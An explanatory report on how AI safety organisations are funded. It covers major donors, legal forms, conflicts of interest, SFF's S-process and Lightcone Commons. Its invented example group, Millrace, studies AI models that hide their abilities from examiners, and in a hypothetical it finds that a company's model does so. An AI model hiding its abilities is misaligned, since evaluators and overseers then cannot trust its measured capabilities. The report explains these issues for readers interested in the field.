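# How AI safety organisations raise money, and the conflicts of interest this creates

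## Who pays for AI safety work, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

AI safety organisations try to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes serious harm through accidents, misuse, or people losing control of it. Some run experiments, some test models that AI companies are about to release, and others draft policy or campaign for laws. Most depend on donations, and a few very rich people give most of the money. Much of their wealth comes from technology companies, and some of it from AI companies, so an organisation can be funded by someone who stands to gain or lose from its findings.

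Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat giving to AI safety work as a philanthropic sector of its own. The sector is young, and its funding has clearly grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates: about $9 million of spending in 2017, and about $40 million in 2019 from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. In 2025 the main funders gave more than half a billion dollars. These estimates use different methods, so the exact growth rate means little.

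### The organisations and their legal forms

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and investigated a breach at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. Third-party evaluators, such as Apollo Research, test companies' models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Policy groups, such as the Institute for Law & AI, write for officials and legislators.

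Campaign groups address the public. ControlAI, for instance, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes such videos as a change of strategy after a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously and training people who went on to jobs in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Safety companies sell tools for testing, securing or monitoring AI systems, and raise money from investors.

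Research nonprofits in the United States are usually charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can make up only a limited part of its work. Tax law also separates public charities from private foundations, which face stricter rules. A charity funded by gifts usually keeps its public status by getting at least a third of its support from the public. Gifts from a single private donor count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support, while grants from governments and other public charities generally count in full. This matters in a field with few donors, because a group that relies on one billionaire's direct gifts can have trouble meeting the test, while the same sum from a public charity that chose the group independently would cause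 no problem.

A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit for its purpose and may take some part in elections, so long as electoral work is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable tax deduction. Some groups run both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for advocacy. Neither a public charity nor a 501(c)(4) generally has to publish its donors' names, so outsiders often learn who pays only if the recipient or the funder discloses it. Money meant for elections can also go to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it acts independently of the candidates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

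A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and the company must report on its public purpose to them but not to the public. Safety start-ups use this form, but so do Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, so it is hard to tell from the label alone what a company does.

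### Where the money comes from

Large donors are by far the largest source of money for AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money distributed by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), among other channels. Pooled funds combine gifts from several donors and leave the choice of recipients to grantmakers, who decide or advise on where gifts go. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors. Patrons give repeatedly or at a named level and receive recognition, access or a role in return. Small donors can fund single projects on Manifund, a public platform for grants.

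Investors buy shares in safety companies. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations, offers grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits and investments of up to $5 million to companies, sometimes much more. AI companies contribute cash and computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Governments also pay for research. In the United States, the AI Forge programme, run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work.

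A university group can receive government, corporate and charitable money in a single grant. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which awards grants from a pool of more than £27 million. The project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funds.

The fullest public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which gave these figures on 1 November 2026. Each share is a figure divided by its column total.

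| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
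| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2% | $20m | 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $11m | 1% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | about $10m | 1% |
| Manifund | $6m | 1% | $8m | under 1% |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | under 1% | $4m | under 1% |
| **Total listed** | **about $566m** | | **about $1,852m** | |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 54%, even though its own giving more than doubles. The second figure is uncertain because it counts the full $1 billion that Coefficient has allocated to all catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics as well as AI. If $700 million of that went to AI, the share would be 45%. The 54% could just as easily be too low, because the $250 million listed for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is Manifund's estimate.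 The foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants, and without that $250 million Coefficient's share would be 62%. Forecasts for the other funders are also rough. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million, while the current one puts it at $200 million. Coefficient's share seems to be roughly half, and on any of these assumptions it remains the largest funder by a factor of nearly three or more.

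The 2025 column is also incomplete, because it adds up the grants in Coefficient's public database, which leaves some out. The total includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient later said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, which is more than the $324 million the database shows for its whole AI fund.

The table may count some dollars twice, because Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. But removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together would change Coefficient's expected 2026 share by less than one percentage point. The effect of omissions is harder to estimate. The table leaves out Nvidia's computing, most government programmes, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and the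 Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit that made $7 million of grants in 2025.

Counting by funder also hides some concentration among the donors. In 2026 Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round, and Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. Both men also back the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer grantmaking platform. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can apply to SFF or Lightcone, where different people judge the application, but much of the money still comes from the same two donors.

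They may also gain or lose money depending on how well the AI industry does. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of both men's wealth depends on AI, and according to the EA Forum, Macroscopic invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds.

Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding but still considers the field underfunded for the size of the risk. For comparison, it points to climate philanthropy, which amounted to some $9–15 billion in 2023. That is 16 to 26 times Manifund's total for 2025. The amount of money available also affects independence, because an organisation that can easily replace a lost grant has less reason to worry about offending its funder.

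Critics interpret this concentration of funding differently. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into the cause. They included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and Open Philanthropy objected. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a larger map, *Nearly $3 Billion*, which put the total at about $2.9 billion.

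That total is about five times what Manifund lists for 2025, but the two figures do not conflict, because a map of funding links shows who has financed whom over many years. A sum of those links can include commitments long before anyone spends the money. In September 2026, for example, the German investor Jan Beckers promised the GTR fund €50 million, to be paid over three to seven years. The sum also counts money twice when one organisation passes a grant on to another. Manifund's own database, Trace, which goes back to 2007, holds $3.5 billion of grants from more than 800 funders, so a cumulative figure near $3 billion is not surprising. Weiss-Blatt's argument about concentration is sound, and Manifund's table supports it. Sacks's conclusion also requires evidence that the public would trust AI more if these groups had not existed, which a total of grants cannot provide.

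### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary interest is typically money.

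The US Institute of Medicine adopted a similar definition in 2009, which the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* sets out. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence on actions as well as judgement. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, also required that people reasonably believe the risk is substantial. In every version, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could sway a judgement that ought to serve a primary one, whether or not it does.

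Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore describes their position and doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing. A judge who steps aside from a case about her brother's company is not confessing to corruption. The National Academies give two reasons for examining the situation rather than the person's motives. The first is that outsiders can seldom establish a motive, particularly when the work consists of hundreds of small decisions, and seriously trying to would be intrusive and slow. The second is that people are often unaware of what influences them. If a gift does distort a researcher's findings, that is a different problem, perhaps misconduct, and calls for different procedures.

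The National Academies argue against judging research by its results alone and ignoring its funding, because most people who rely on a result cannot check it, and those who can may finish too late. In AI safety, the strength of this argument depends on the work. It is weaker for a published experiment on an openly available model, which anyone with the skill and computing power can rerun. It is much stronger when an evaluator examines an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, because no one outside can repeat the test.

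Applying the definition requires identifying the primary interest, which differs across the field. Researchers owe their readers accurate findings. Evaluators owe an accurate judgement to everyone who will rely on it, including people who never paid for it. Campaigners promise that their positions serve the cause they name, but not that they are neutral. Grantmakers owe their donors an honest choice among applicants, and tax-exempt grantmakers owe this to the public too.

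*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that training, curiosity and a personal stake in a subject are part of being a researcher. By that account, someone who works on AI safety because she thinks AI could kill everyone has no conflict of interest, though she may well be biased. The distinction between such interests and conflicts of interest is not entirely clear, because both Thompson and the National Academies count career advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and neither source holds that money corrupts more than the other interests. A secondary interest can also be avoiding a loss, as *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* notes, and for a nonprofit the most obvious loss is a grant that the funder does not renew.

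Thompson and the National Academies assess the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger relative to the recipient's income or budget, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the person has more freedom of judgement. The harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it.

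Much AI safety work rates high on several of these factors. One funder may supply most of a budget for years. Methods are new, so researchers have wide discretion over what to test and what counts as a failure. Governments and companies may act on the results. But a relationship that creates a conflict may also serve the primary interest. The National Academies give the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment and whose help a hospital needs to run the trial properly. Similarly, an evaluator may be able to see an unreleased model only with the company's cooperation.

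### Three things that money does

Funding affects which AI safety organisations exist, what they do, and how other people see them. Arguments about funding often conflate these three effects. A hypothetical organisation, Millrace, can show how they differ.

Three researchers want to start Millrace to test whether AI models hide their abilities from examiners. They apply to a large donor, whose grantmaker can fund five of forty proposals and picks theirs. She declines, among others, a plan to study AI's effect on wages and a campaign to halt the training of larger models. Nobody asks Millrace to change its plan, and its founders believed in it before they had heard of the donor. But if grantmakers choose this way for ten years, the field will have many organisations like Millrace and few labour economists.

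This selection creates no conflict of interest inside Millrace. The grantmaker might have one if, for example, she were a friend of the founders, but the tilt can equally come from honest choices by someone with firm views. The tilt is also hard to detect by reviewing papers one at a time. Thompson observes that in medicine, peer review checks the results of individual projects better than the overall direction of research.

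Three years later Millrace has twelve staff and a budget of $3 million, of which $2.4 million comes from the same donor, who also owns shares in an AI company. Millrace discovers that this company's newest model hides some of its abilities, and the donor will decide in six weeks whether to renew his grant. The director orders another round of checks and moves the finding from the paper's title to its fourth page, although the donor has not asked her to do either. Perhaps she would have been just as careful about any other company, and she may sincerely believe that she was. But the money could have influenced the work, and the conflict of interest existed before the discovery and would have existed even if she had published the next morning. Funding can also create pressure to exaggerate risks, because a donor who fears AI may be readier to renew a grant after an alarming result than after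 a dull one.

Suppose the director publishes the next morning, with the finding in the title, and the finding is correct. A legislator's aide with one afternoon to gather evidence sees who paid for the work and puts it aside. Or he reads the harsh verdict on the donor's own company and wonders whether Millrace is trying too hard to look independent. Thompson describes the same suspicion about professors with industry ties, saying that students may discount their criticisms of industry as overcompensation. Knowing the donor's name is enough to make the aide doubt the paper, even if it contains no error or bias.

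A researcher would need different evidence to measure each of these effects. To detect selection, she would have to compare funded proposals with declined ones. Influence might show up in differences between similar studies with different funders. To measure perception, she could show readers the same paper with the funder's name changed. The effects also need different remedies. If the donor gave Millrace ten years of funding at once, with no renewal to worry about, the director would have much less reason to hesitate over a finding. But this would not address selection or perception, because the thirty-five declined proposals would still be unfunded and the aide would still see the donor's name on the paper.

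## How do large donors and pooled funds decide who gets a grant?

Suppose Millrace's three founders need $300,000 for their first year. They can try to get the attention of Coefficient Giving's staff, apply to SFF or Lightcone Commons, or find someone with a small budget and permission to spend it quickly. These routes differ in who decides and how long the decision takes. On most of them, it helps if the person deciding already knows the founders.

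### Coefficient Giving finds most of its own grantees

According to Manifund, Coefficient's staff usually find grants through their own research rather than applications. Of the 119 people who work on its grants, 43 are on teams focused on AI. Coefficient does run open calls for training, events, media and other field-building work, and says it will decide within three months. It also invites founders to propose new safety organisations through a programme called Project Tailwind. Outside these routes, a group like Millrace mostly has to wait for a staff member to notice it.

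Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) put the amount at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. Resolution had no record of its own yet, so Coefficient presumably based its decision on the people and their plan.

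According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Neither condition depends on its research results, so Resolution has little financial reason, for now, to prefer one finding to another, and it says it will also look for evidence that alignment is hard. But Coefficient is its only funder to start with, and Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it can show success. It may feel more pressure to please funders later, when it needs a renewal or a second donor.

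Coefficient Giving has been making larger grants and deciding on them faster. It says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it has shortened its grant investigations and encourages grantees to consider how they could spend more, for example on computing and salaries. Of all the grants above $20 million it has made for global catastrophic risks, most were made in 2026. Shorter investigations save good applicants months of waiting, but they probably also make staff rely more on what they already know about a person.

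Outsiders have trouble following these choices. Coefficient has announced the Resolution grant and a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, but its public grants database lists neither.

### How the S-process divides the money

SFF takes applications and assesses them through the S-process, which gives several evaluators a say without requiring them to agree. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process. Millrace would fill in one long form, and would need to be a charity, a company, or a project with a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives money on its behalf).

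Applicants who submit the form also request a speculation grant, a fast grant that one person can approve. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who may stay anonymous. Most successful applicants get the money within a month of approval.

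A speculation grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the main round. Evaluators can add an application that hasn't received a speculation grant, but they rarely do. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so nearly everyone who reached the evaluators had first persuaded a Speculator. The figure excludes applicants who didn't reach the evaluators.

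The evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, then draw a curve for each group showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The curve normally falls, because a group's first hire usually matters more than its twentieth. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. An algorithm uses both sets of curves to calculate the grant sizes. The funder can then make final adjustments, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

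In an invented example, a funder has $500,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. They score three groups by the value of the first, second and third $100,000 that each group might receive.

| Evaluator | Alder | Birch | Millrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 7, 3 | 6, 5, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 2, 1, 0 | 8, 5, 1 | 9, 6, 2 |

The funder values the first four blocks of $100,000 that Ana directs at 10, 8, 6 and 2, and Ben's first three at 9, 5 and 1. The five highest of these numbers are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5, so Ana directs three blocks and Ben two, in the order Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana, Ben. Each puts the next block where it would do the most good by their own scores, counting what the group has already received:

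1. Ana gives $100,000 to Alder, which she scores at 10.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to Millrace, at 9.
3. Ana gives Alder a second block, at 7.
4. Ana now values a third block for Alder at only 3, so she gives Birch its first, at 6.
5. Ben gives Millrace a second block, at 6, because a second block for Birch would score 5.

Alder and Millrace each end up with $200,000 and Birch with $100,000. Millrace gets this much even though Ana thinks it nearly worthless, because one enthusiastic evaluator can get a group a large grant if the funder trusts that evaluator enough. If the funder averaged the scores instead, Alder and Birch would get $200,000 each and Millrace $100,000. SFF uses both approaches by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. The funder can give it money to direct as well.

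In SFF's published results for 2025, many grants depended on a few evaluators. Principles of Intelligence, a research group, was recommended for $1,014,000, of which $1,002,000 came from a single track of three evaluators. An SFF grant is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators as a group favoured the recipient. Letting a few evaluators secure a grant can help unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it also makes the results depend heavily on who the evaluators are.

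About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give too. The algorithm boosted applicants who opted for a pledge, because their grants would bring in outside money.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The 2026 main round, which Moskovitz and Tallinn paid for together, was the first SFF had run for more than one funder. SFF had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations. It expects to pay out $63.64 million in connection with the round. These figures are about $1.4 million lower than those SFF first announced on 30 September.

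SFF divides its evaluators into a Main Track, a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated power, and a Fairness Track concerned with people AI might leave behind.

| Who recommended the money | 2025 | Estimate for 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six evaluators | $14.97m | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track, three evaluators | $13.99m | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track, three evaluators | $1.80m | $2–4m | $8.02m |
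| Synthetic mean | $3.58m | – | $10.40m |
| **Total** | **$34.33m** | **$14–28m** | **$63.13m** |

The Freedom Track's evaluators accounted for almost half of the 2026 total. Evaluators can recommend applications from any track, so this share doesn't measure how much went to projects about freedom. In 2025 they recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at the freedom theme received $1.11 million. The 2026 share probably reflects which evaluators the funders chose to follow more than which subjects they wanted to support.

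Before the results came out, an evaluator from the Main Track published *SFF is very suboptimal*, complaining that SFC had promised 30 hours of work but required much more, that the software was full of bugs, and that several evaluators lacked the experience for the job. The evaluator had read none of the applications in full and said that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. One colleague's curves implied that no group could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of them after the two discussed it. The algorithm processes a mistaken curve in the same way as a considered one, so a mistake like this can change the size of a grant.

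The evaluator also thought that colleagues gave too little thought to what other funders would do. If Coefficient would have funded a group anyway, a grant from SFF mostly saves Coefficient money. Applicants had waited five months for a decision. Even so, the evaluator guessed that the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget, and considered SFF clearly beneficial overall.

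A second evaluator from the round endorsed all of these complaints, and added that SFF had suggested waiting until September to write about the most serious concern. SFC replied that several details were wrong. It said evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that the bug that had made skimming impossible affected three proposals and lasted less than a day. It found four damaged notes in its edit log. SFC added that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have to wait for the round to finish. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health found SFF's form much easier. Two of the twelve evaluators may not represent the rest, but SFC's corrections don't refute the most important complaint, that the curves often failed to express what the evaluators believed.

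A more serious dispute concerned grants that evaluators wanted to make and SFC did not. SFC can refuse to process a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 contested proposals. SFC at first told Speculators and evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. The panel's opinions are not binding, although SFC used them when deciding which grants to block. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes the original statement as a miscommunication, for which SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

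Four panel members agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC had chosen the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety.

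Organisations in the same field as an applicant are likely to know whether its proposal is reckless, but they may also compete with it for staff, attention and future grants. SFC shows each organisation's answers only to its own staff and the funders, so that members can speak freely. But this secrecy prevents an applicant from pointing out that a reviewer is a rival, and five of the nine members remain anonymous.

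In September Ashkie acknowledged that the round's process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to process some applications that evaluators had recommended. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. The first rule is easy to defend, but the second requires SFC to predict how the public will react, and will presumably affect campaigners more than laboratory researchers. The Main Track evaluator had already complained about confusing eligibility policies, some of which were meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy.

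Three days after announcing its results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. It said his public statements were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the funders will not pay the rest. SFF had recommended $258,000 for his research in 2025. Private donors are free to choose whom they support, and SFF gave its reason openly. But other applicants now have reason to be careful about what they say in public until their money arrives, since SFF can withdraw a recommendation over it.

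### Regranting, donor advisers and Lightcone Commons

Waiting six months for a grant is hard for three people without salaries. Regranting is meant to be faster. A funder gives someone a budget, and that person makes grants on their own judgement. SFF's Speculators and the regrantors on Manifund, where proposals are public, both work this way. Manifund distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and the start of November 2026. One of its regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch, runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within a week and mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000.

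Large funders also delegate small grants to other organisations. In September, Coefficient handed its career development programme to BlueDot Impact, along with money to run it. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, averaging about $7,200 each, and decides on its smallest grants in about five days. Resolution's $108 million base also includes a regranting budget, so one decision at Coefficient made Resolution a grantmaker too.

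Fast grants are still competitive. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in 2026, it funded 33 of 581 applications. A regrantor can support an unusual idea that a committee would reject, but nobody else may check whether the recipient is the regrantor's friend. Public proposals on Manifund at least let outsiders ask about such relationships.

Donor advisers work for the people giving money. Longview Philanthropy, for example, designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and recommends grants. It seeks advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year, while its private funds accept donors giving more than $100,000. Longview has no open calls at the moment and looks for candidates through its own research, so Millrace cannot apply.

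Donors with less money could use Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which collected $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, according to Longview. Those donors gave an average of about $690 and let Longview's staff choose the grants, but Longview is now closing the fund. An adviser that also runs funds has a secondary interest, since it may prefer to recommend its own fund over an equally good outside option. Coefficient is in a similar position as it expands its advice to other major donors, because it has grantees who need more funders.

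Lightcone Commons tries to bring funders together on one platform. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, announced it in July 2026. It uses a redesigned S-process with a shorter application, and applicants don't need a speculation grant first. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that funders can follow any evaluators they like, bring their own, or choose groups directly. He is an evaluator on the platform and has taken part in SFF four times.

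The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, sets out two principles. Participants fund what they value most, and when several want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder is giving away $9 million and another $1 million, and both want Millrace to have its $300,000, the first would pay $270,000 and the second $30,000. This removes the incentive to wait for the other to pay, which is a common problem when donors act separately.

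The platform charges 5% on top of each grant, with discounts for funders who give a lot through it. The full fee on Millrace's $300,000 would be $15,000, with $9,000 going to the platform and $6,000 to the evaluators whose advice the funders followed. The evaluators' share pays them for work that SFF's evaluators found burdensome, but it also gives them a reason to win over funders, who may not know for years whether the advice was good.

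Lightcone Commons expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, although at least one, the forecasting company Manifold Markets, had announced that it was receiving $275,000. The platform now aims to run a round every month. It also gives some people, called direct grantors, budgets to make grants immediately. It repays these grants from the first money allocated to the same project in the next round.

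Some of that $45 million comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which its parent, EA Funds, closed in August 2026. The fund had made small grants since 2017, often to individuals. For years it made between 100 and 200 annually, but in 2025 it made only 20. The departing managers partly blamed the closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees.

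About another $900,000 went to starting a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. It plans to make grants of $10,000 to $150,000, mainly for early work, and to decide on each application in six to eight weeks. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that large grants to established organisations depend on someone having made the first small ones. None of the fund's grants were public by November, so it is too early to tell whether it will work better than its predecessor.

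### When grantmakers know the applicants

The people who judge applications in this field often run organisations that need grants. Lundin, one of fifteen confirmed evaluators at Lightcone Commons, is also raising money for his own fund. Habryka, another evaluator there, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025. Nate Soares evaluates for Lightcone Commons and did so for SFF in 2025. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which receives money from SFF.

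In 2025, Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six evaluators on SFF's Main Track. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI that year, with only $46,000 coming from the Main Track and the rest from the Freedom Track. The small Main Track share would be expected if Soares and Bourgon had left the scoring of MIRI to others, but it doesn't prove that they did, because SFF doesn't publish each evaluator's scores. Even an evaluator who doesn't score his own organisation may influence colleagues who do, because evaluators can read each other's notes and question each other.

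SFF's published rules for the 2026 round cover eligibility, deadlines and how much of each application evaluators must read, but not when an evaluator must stand aside. The Long-Term Future Fund did publish a policy on this. Its managers expected to make many grants to people they had dealt with before, so they decided that relatively few conflicts should block a grant or keep a manager from voting. Instead, they aimed to disclose relevant conflicts when recommending a grant, though they generally did not publish recusals or the reasons for them.

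This kind of disclosure helps donors judge the grants a fund makes. It helps rejected applicants much less, because they won't find out if a voting manager was close to a competitor. It also depends on regular reporting, and the fund's last narrative report covered grants up to March 2024.

Strict recusal can also make a funder miss good grants. In the earlier example, suppose Ben is an old friend of Millrace's director and has to ignore Millrace. His first block then goes to Birch, Ana's choices shift, and the funder ends up giving $200,000 to Alder, $300,000 to Birch and nothing to Millrace. The rule has worked if Ben liked Millrace only because of the friendship, but the funder has missed a good grant if he was the one evaluator who understood the research. In a small field it can be hard to tell which is true, because people who understand an unusual research agenda have often worked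 with those who pursue it.

The best argument for letting insiders decide is that they may know things about applicants that outsiders don't. A new research group has few published results, but a former colleague may know whether its founders finish what they start or hide bad news. Insiders may also know why another funder turned a group down. A funder without that knowledge can suffer from adverse selection, in which the weakest applicants end up with the funders who know least about them. The complaints about SFF's 2026 round partly support this argument, because some were about evaluators who lacked experience and information about particular organisations.

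Critics can reply that evaluators can understand a subject without knowing the applicants. A specialist from a neighbouring field could assess Millrace's experiments without having shared an office with its founders. Insiders also tend to share assumptions about which risks matter, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, and capable people outside their circle may never come to a Speculator's attention. Adding evaluators with other interests helps only if the funder follows their recommendations. In 2025 the Fairness Track had as many evaluators as the Freedom Track but directed about an eighth as much money. Tallinn may have trusted the Fairness evaluators less, or they may have found fewer proposals they liked.

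The case for relying on insiders seems strongest for a first grant of perhaps $50,000, when funders have little to go on except what people say about the founders. It is weaker for a grant of several million dollars to an established group, because outsiders can read the group's published work and the funder can afford to pay reviewers with no ties to the applicant.

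## What do patrons and small donors pay for, and what do they get?

Donors with $500 to give, or even $50,000, rarely have their own adviser or evaluator. They can give to a pooled fund, respond to a public appeal, or become a patron of one organisation. Organisations want these donors for their money and, in the United States, because having many donors helps a charity keep its tax status.

### What patrons get for their gifts

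Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven. It mostly offers its donors souvenirs and recognition. Donors who give more than $1,000 get a T-shirt and can claim a place on LessWrong's donor leaderboard. Those who give more than $2,000 can have a plaque on the campus, and those who give more than $20,000 can have a meeting room or gazebo named after them. One donor who gave $150,000 has a garden named after him. MIRI offers less. Its *Top Contributors* lists people who have given at least $5,000 and want the recognition. FAR AI's *Support our mission* has no giving levels, but it invites people considering a large gift to speak to the staff.

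Donors to Longview Philanthropy's private funds, which start at $100,000, can talk to its grantmakers, according to Longview. It sends reports on these funds only to their donors, and says this lets it support riskier or confidential projects. Donors to its public Emerging Challenges Fund got an annual report that anyone could read.

The NeoRenaissance Institute, a new nonprofit that plans to open in Los Angeles, has a more elaborate scheme. It wants to raise $10 million over three years, and NeoRenaissance Institute's *Support the Institute* sets out these terms:

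| Gift | What the donor gets |
|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | Name in the annual report; a research digest twice a year |
| $250,000 or more | Name in publications; quarterly research updates; an invitation to the annual workshop |
| $1,000,000 or more | A named research programme; a seat on the Advisory Council; a yearly private briefing with the director |

The NeoRenaissance Institute has barely started. Its *News & Timeline* scheduled the first hires and first papers for the second half of 2026. The institute plans to study the basic science of AI, including why models make things up and how to measure their uncertainty. This work is broadly relevant to safety, but quite different from the research on deception and loss of control that most organisations in this field do. The institute's terms are therefore a useful example of what a patron can be offered, but weak evidence of what AI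 safety groups usually offer.

Suppose Millrace, the invented group that tests whether models hide their abilities, adopted the same terms. Printing a patron's name in the annual report would give its researchers no new reason to prefer one finding to another. Readers would even benefit from seeing the name in publications, because they would learn who had paid.

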